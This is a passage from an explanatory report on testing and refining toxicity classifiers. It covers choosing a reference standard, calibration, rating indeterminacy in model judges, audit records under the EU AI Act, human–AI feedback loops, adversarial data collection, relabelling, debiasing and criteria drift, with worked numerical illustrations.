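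| | Majority labels | Individual primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle: precision | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Oracle: recall | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Oracle: ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Real classifier: precision | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Real classifier: recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Real classifier: ROC AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The oracle's recall means that when an annotator's settled view is that a comment is toxic, the majority disagrees about half the time. Even a classifier that reproduced the majority perfectly would therefore leave up about half of what individual annotators find toxic. The same method hardly changed the score on a task with clearer answers. The oracle was still 99.7% accurate at identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, compared with 62.6% at judging the credibility of articles.

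The size of the drop on toxicity is less certain than the drop itself. When Gordon and colleagues estimated *e* from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, the oracle's ROC AUC was 0.81. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, using each person's most common answer as the true primary label. The correction moved measured accuracy only 27% closer to the accuracy on those answers. The oracle's accuracy is the best that any classifier could achieve, but its recall is not, although the paper treats both as upper limits. A classifier that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1, and the real classifier's recall was already slightly higher than the oracle's.

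This method doesn't remove a bias that most annotators share, because it counts every annotator equally. The copying classifier agrees with eight annotators on all 100 posts and with the other two on 80, an average of 96%. The classifier that clears the dialect posts averages 84%. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not represent the people a classifier affects, and that this can be a bigger problem for their method than for an ordinary test.

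### Calibration and soft-label metrics

A team can also test the classifier's scores rather than its decisions. To check calibration, the team sorts the test posts into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of "offensive" labels there. The average gap, weighted by the number of posts in each band, is the calibration error.

A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. In the example, 36% of all the individual labels are "offensive", so a classifier that gave every post a score of 0.36 would have a calibration error of zero. The team therefore also needs a measure that compares each post's score with that post's own labels, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences).

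These measures still need a reference standard, and changing the standard can reverse the classifiers' ranking. The table adds a third classifier, which predicts the annotators' shares exactly: 1 for the offensive posts, 0.8 for the harmless dialect posts and 0 for the rest. It uses a decision threshold of 0.5. The last row assumes that 10% of the site's readers object to the dialect posts and that readers agree with the annotators about everything else.

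| Reference standard and measure | Copies the majority | Clears dialect posts | Predicts annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels: accuracy | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Each annotator's labels: average accuracy | 96% | 84% | 96% |
| Annotators' shares: mean squared error | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Site's policy: accuracy | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Readers' shares: mean squared error | 0.162 | 0.002 | 0.098 |

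For squared error, lower is better. The classifier that clears the dialect posts comes last on all three measures that use the annotators' labels and first on the two that use the policy or the readers. Testing with soft labels instead of majority labels changes how the same annotators' opinions are counted, but not the opinions themselves. Likewise, because the researchers in the simulation of skewed pools knew what a balanced pool would have said, they could see errors in the scores that F1 missed.

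The team therefore has to choose the standard before it compares classifiers. If it calculates all five rows first, it can justify whichever classifier it already prefers.

### When one person would accept two labels

Scoring a classifier against individual annotators' labels still assumes that each person has one answer. Someone who reads "Whatever you say, boss" without context may think "offensive" and "not offensive" are both reasonable, but they have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this forced choice affects the selection of a model judge, a language model that rates the output of other AI systems. A team choosing a model annotator faces the same problem.

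Suppose people and two models have these views of a comment, with each model answering many times:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | "Toxic" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| First model | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The first model reproduces people's views exactly, but when a comment could go either way, it answers "toxic" and they answer "not toxic". An ordinary test would find the first model 30 points off and the second perfect. Suppose a site hides any comment that more than half of people could reasonably call toxic. The figure for this comment is 70%, so the site should hide it. It would do so with the first model but not with the second.

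Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick a single answer, their answers can't reveal their underlying views unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers are reasonable. In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that the judge models picked by standard tests performed up to 31% worse than those picked by their own method. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh in the standard test on toxicity ratings, but Mistral Small best matched people's decisions about what to filter out.

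These results depend on an assumption about which other answers people would have accepted, because the people in the original datasets had given only one answer each. The researchers tried a range of possibilities, based on how the models behaved when asked for every reasonable answer. The experiments show how badly a standard test could mislead a team, but not how often it does. The models are also several generations old.

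Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it, or letting people tick every label they would accept. A team that already has forced answers can collect both forced and unforced answers for a small sample and use these pairs to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 pairs worked almost as well as full information. If a team can't collect any pairs, comparing the shares of people and model runs that chose each label usually works better than comparing majority labels.

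A team should also run a model judge more than once, because its consistency seems to depend on the task. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that judges gave inconsistent scores to the same generated text across runs, whereas Reiter and colleagues found that models mostly repeated their labels for tweets.

### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor who receives only the final labels can repeat the team's test but can't question it. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which researchers release labels. For one of the disputed dialect posts, each level would tell an auditor something more:

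- The majority label says that the post is offensive.
- The share of annotators who chose each label shows that 20% disagreed.
- Individual labels with anonymous identification numbers show that the same two people disagreed about all 20 of these posts.
- Background information about the annotators could show that those two speak the dialect.

The first level is the most common, but it can hide how much individual annotators disagree with the majority. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority's labels for disgust. They recommend releasing each annotator's labels, describing how the team recruited annotators and assigned texts to them, and sharing annotators' backgrounds where researchers can do so responsibly.

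To run the tests in this section, an auditor would also need the guidelines in force when each label was made, each text's chance of selection, and a record of whether the annotator saw a model's suggestion. They would need the classifier's raw scores and threshold too, since decisions alone can't show poor calibration. Paired-sentence and functional tests require permission to run new texts through the classifier, which no stored dataset can provide.

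European law will require some of these records. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable practices for managing that data, including its origin, its annotation and labelling, and assumptions about what it should measure. The last item comes close to requiring a reference standard. According to VDE, a German technology association, the Act's technical documentation must describe labelling procedures and dataset versions.

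These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and marking exams, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 would cover a classifier that sorts job applications, but not a filter for comments on a news site if, as is probable, the filter isn't high-risk. For systems built without training, a paragraph of the Act still applies the data rules to the test sets, as quoted in Davenport's slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, from the text before the 2026 amendments.

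Checking for bias may require sensitive information, such as an annotator's or author's ethnicity. The European Union's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to extend this basis to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

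Article 10 doesn't specify whose judgement the labels should reflect. A company could record exactly how its ten annotators labelled the 100 posts and still test its classifier against the majority's mistake. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but they will have difficulty finding this one without labels from outside the pool. Technical standards may eventually define an adequate check. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

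## Refining the classifier over repeated rounds

Few teams stop after one test. They use the classifier's mistakes to improve the labels, then train it again, usually several times. A typical round has five steps:

1. Reviewers, meaning annotators who check the classifier's output, read texts that it seems to have got wrong. This finds faults but doesn't fix any.
2. They relabel texts whose original label was a slip, which removes random error.
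3. The team rewrites any guideline that people have read in different ways and relabels the texts it affects, which makes the labels more consistent.
4. The team adds examples of texts that the classifier handles badly, such as harmless tweets about football, to fill gaps left by sampling.
5. The team retrains the classifier and tests it again, in case the repairs have caused new errors.

None of these steps removes a bias that the reviewers share, such as a misreading of a dialect.

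### Where the rounds lead

A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows what happens over several rounds. Suppose a classifier flags a share *m*₀ of a certain kind of comment. Reviewers accept its label with probability *a* and otherwise judge for themselves, flagging a share *p*. If the retrained classifier reproduces the share of flags in the reviewed labels, each round gives

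new rate = *a* × old rate + (1 − *a*) × *p*

and the rate after *t* rounds is

*p* + *a*^*t* (*m*₀ − *p*)

With *a* = 0.8, *m*₀ = 0.6 and *p* = 0.3, the rate falls to 0.45 after three rounds and 0.40 after five. It keeps approaching 0.30, the reviewers' own rate. If only 10% of these comments break the site's policy, the classifier will still flag 20 percentage points too many, however many rounds the team runs.

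A threshold can stop even this progress. Suppose the classifier can't tell these comments apart and flags anything that scores above 0.5. It first flags all of them, because 0.6 is above the threshold. The reviewers reduce the share of flags to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so the retrained classifier flags every comment again. Further rounds change nothing unless reviewers accept fewer than about 29% of its labels.

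In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyse a related case, in which a model's unreviewed labels enter the next training set alongside new labels from people. They imagine photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor". A classifier that always picks the more likely label will label every new photograph of this kind "nurse", which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that chose "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the proportions stable.

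They also prove a limit on how far the labels can drift. If each newly trained model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, the total added bias can't exceed δ divided by the share of new labels that people supply. With δ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 20 points if people supply a tenth of the new labels and 4 points if they supply half. The proof assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start. The limit applies to drift from their original labels, so any bias in those labels remains.

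### When the model changes its reviewers

Working with a model may change how people judge texts on their own. Suppose that in each round of the illustration, the reviewers' own flag rate also moves a tenth of the way towards the classifier's. Both rates then settle at

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.40

The reviewers and the classifier now flag comments at the same rate, and the team has no sign that the reviewers would once have flagged only 30% of them.

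In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a shift of this kind in an experiment with faces. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group before seeing the network's answer. They chose "more sad" for about 51% of groups in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. Because they answered first, they can't simply have been copying the network's response to the same faces. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such shift.

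The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a bias of 3 percentage points towards "sad", and its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "sad" every time. A model relies more on a slight bias when the labels give it little else to learn from, so correcting careless labelling errors can reduce bias as well as random error.

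A model can also improve people's judgement. In another of their experiments, participants estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and participants underestimated its influence on them. None of these tasks involved labelling text. The researchers also did not train a second network on the altered judgements, so the face experiment covers only one round of the loop.

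The influence can remain after the model is gone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for every sample with 60% dark cells. In their third experiment, with 243 people, the error rates on those samples were:

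| Group | While the AI gave advice | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Not warned about AI errors | 35% | 24% |
| Warned about AI errors | 32% | 15% |
| Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning hardly helped while the AI was assisting participants. In the unassisted trials, the warned group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so this experiment is weak evidence that warnings work. Warnings had a clearer effect in the two earlier experiments. Because the unassisted trials came straight after the assisted ones, the experiment does not show how long the bias lasts.

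In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers from their photographs. Stereotyping increased when participants received suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes and reversed when the suggestions contradicted them. Because participants could see the suggestions as they chose, the result may reflect anchoring rather than a lasting change.

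Reviewers may also be worse at resisting small biases than large ones. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people adopted a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only extreme bias. If reviewers behave similarly, they will accept more of a classifier's labels as its bias shrinks, and the last of the bias will disappear most slowly. The paper argues that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. Taori and Hashimoto's result suggests the compounding need not continue indefinitely if people keep supplying independent labels. Some of those labels should come from annotators who have never worked with the model.

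### Writing texts to fool the classifier

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they come across. To find more, a team can ask people to write texts that the classifier will get wrong. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this over four rounds with 20 trained annotators, who produced about 41,000 texts. The researchers trained the first model on 11 existing datasets of hateful and toxic language. Annotators typed in a text, saw at once whether the model had misclassified it, and tried again. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the new texts and updated the guidelines.

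From the second round on, half of the texts were copies of other texts, edited slightly to reverse the correct label. These pairs teach the model which words affect the label. For example, changing the target of an attack from "black people" to "the local council" makes a hateful text not hateful.

| Round | Texts that fooled the current model | Annotators' agreement (alpha) | Current model's F1 on round 4 texts |
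|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | not reported | 60.9 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 0.82 | 60.9 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 0.55 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 0.52 | 76.0 |

Accuracy on HateCheck, the set of functional tests described earlier, rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. This probably overstates the improvement, because in the second round the researchers had told annotators to exploit many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for. The second model also did worse than the first on HateCheck's non-hateful posts, classifying only 67% of them correctly, though it recognised 91% of the hateful ones.

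The share of texts that fooled the model barely changed between the last two rounds, but the model may still have been improving, because annotators were getting better at fooling it. The F1 column gives a fairer comparison because every model was tested on the same texts, although some of those texts were written specifically to fool the fourth model. Adding the second round's texts to the training data raised F1 by 14 points, and adding the third round's raised it by about 1.

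Annotators' own habits also shaped the data. Some reused templates, changing only the group under attack, until the researchers banned the practice. The model scored well on new texts by annotators whose work was in its training data, but much worse on texts by other people. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from people whose work was not in the training data.

Like functional tests, this method can find only the mistakes its writers think to look for. Because the texts are invented and 54% of them are hateful, a site must still set its threshold using a sample of real comments.

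### Rechecking labels that a model disputes

A team can also use a model to find mistakes in the labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models, each with four prompts, relabel texts from four datasets as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the text again without seeing either answer.

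| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In three of the four datasets, most of the disputed labels were right, so always adopting the models' answer would have added more errors than it removed. The models' confidence helped to separate the wrong labels from the right ones. When it exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Removing or reversing confidently disputed labels improved the accuracy of trained models by up to 4%.

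But nobody rechecked the labels that matched the models' predictions, so the true error rates could be higher. A random check of such labels, as in Duolingo's review, can reveal mistakes that both the models and the original annotators made.

The method is riskier for opinions. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) applies a similar idea to subjective labels for emotion and morality. The model receives a text with its existing label and is asked to label the text. If the model gives a different label, its answer replaces the original. The paper reports that human evaluators supported the corrections. But in a descriptive task, even a reasonable correction may replace a sincere minority view with a more common one.

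### Debiasing the model or relabelling the data

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers have tried to keep the biased labels and change how the model learns from them. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, added a second classifier that tries to guess a tweet's dialect from the main model's internal representation of it. They then trained the main model to minimise

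α × (error on the offence label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the dialect guess from 50–50)

with α set to 0.05. The model has to predict offence while hiding the dialect.

They tested the method on the two tweet collections in which Sap and colleagues had found a dialect gap. In the larger one, the false positive rate for abusive language on African American English (AAE) tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In the smaller one, the false positive rate on AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that collection as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to test on. Training for longer removed more information about dialect, but eventually accuracy dropped sharply.

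In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several such methods with relabelling on the larger collection. They had GPT-3, an early language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the "toxic" labels on AAE tweets. The last two columns of the table use a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race.

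| Method | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training to rely less on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling reduced false positives only slightly more than the best automated method did, but it was clearly better at narrowing the gap between African American and white authors. It cut the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3. This is probably because the automated methods still penalise the model for classifying a harmless tweet as non-toxic if annotators called it toxic, and relabelling removes that penalty.

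F1 fell by 0.7 points after relabelling, but the test labels had the same bias as the original training labels, so some of that fall may come from correct predictions being scored as errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, since its training data probably contained little African American English (AAE).

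### When the criteria change

Reviewers may change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's output, in most cases lists of the people, places and organisations named in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept lists made up mostly of proper nouns.

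That change could be learning, if the original rule was stricter than they needed, or drift, if they had got used to the model's mistakes. Consistent grading alone doesn't show which it was. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to match their earlier grades. The study is small and its sessions lasted about an hour, so it can't show how much criteria change over months of work.

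To detect such changes, a team can set aside a fixed group of texts, keep them out of training, and have reviewers relabel them every few rounds without seeing the classifier's answers or their own earlier labels. If the texts differ between rounds, the team can't tell from agreement scores alone whether the annotators have changed or the texts have become harder. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, for example, annotators' agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.55 between the second and third rounds, but the third round also contained more subtle hate.

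Some labels will change by accident, so the team should look at the direction of the changes. Suppose 26 of 200 labels change. If 20 go from "harmless" to "offensive" and 6 go the other way, the net change is 14, about 2.7 times its standard error of √26. If the split is 15 to 11, chance could easily explain it.

The team can then give the same texts and the current guidelines to new annotators who have never seen the classifier's output. If they also give the new labels, the change comes from the guidelines, and the people responsible for the policy can decide whether they want it. If only the experienced reviewers give the new labels, they are applying something that nobody has written down. They may have learned a useful distinction, which they should be able to explain so that the team can add it to the guidelines. If they can't, and their labels have moved towards the classifier's, drift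 is more likely.

### When to stop

A team should choose its stopping rules before the first round, or it may stop at whichever result it likes best. Stopping when a round changes very little can end the work too early. In the first illustration, the classifier's rate is 0.40 after five rounds, and the next round would lower it by only 2 percentage points, but it is still 10 points above the reviewers' own rate because they accept most of the classifier's labels. A rule based on a falling number of corrections has the same weakness.

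A test set labelled outside the loop, to the reference standard, is a safer measure of progress. If the old and new classifiers disagree on 50 of 1,000 test texts, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of up to √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points, so a gain of 1 point could be chance. The team might stop after two consecutive rounds with gains too small to distinguish from zero or to justify their cost. It should also keep a second test set unused until the end, because repeatedly choosing between versions on the same texts gradually favours versions that happen to suit those texts.

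If a round raises the error rate for one dialect or one kind of comment beyond a limit set in advance, the team should return to the previous version, even if overall accuracy improves. Under this rule, Vidgen and colleagues might have gone back to their first model after testing their second.

The remaining errors can also show that another round won't help. If independent annotators apply the guidelines carefully and still disagree about most of these errors, the team needs to decide what the policy should be instead of collecting more labels. If the reviewers agree with the classifier but independent annotators agree on a different answer, the team should replace or retrain the reviewers before retraining the classifier.

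Language keeps changing after the last round, as the Chicago researchers found with gang conflicts. Every few months, a site can have people label a few hundred randomly chosen comments without seeing the classifier's decisions, and start another round if the error rate has clearly risen.
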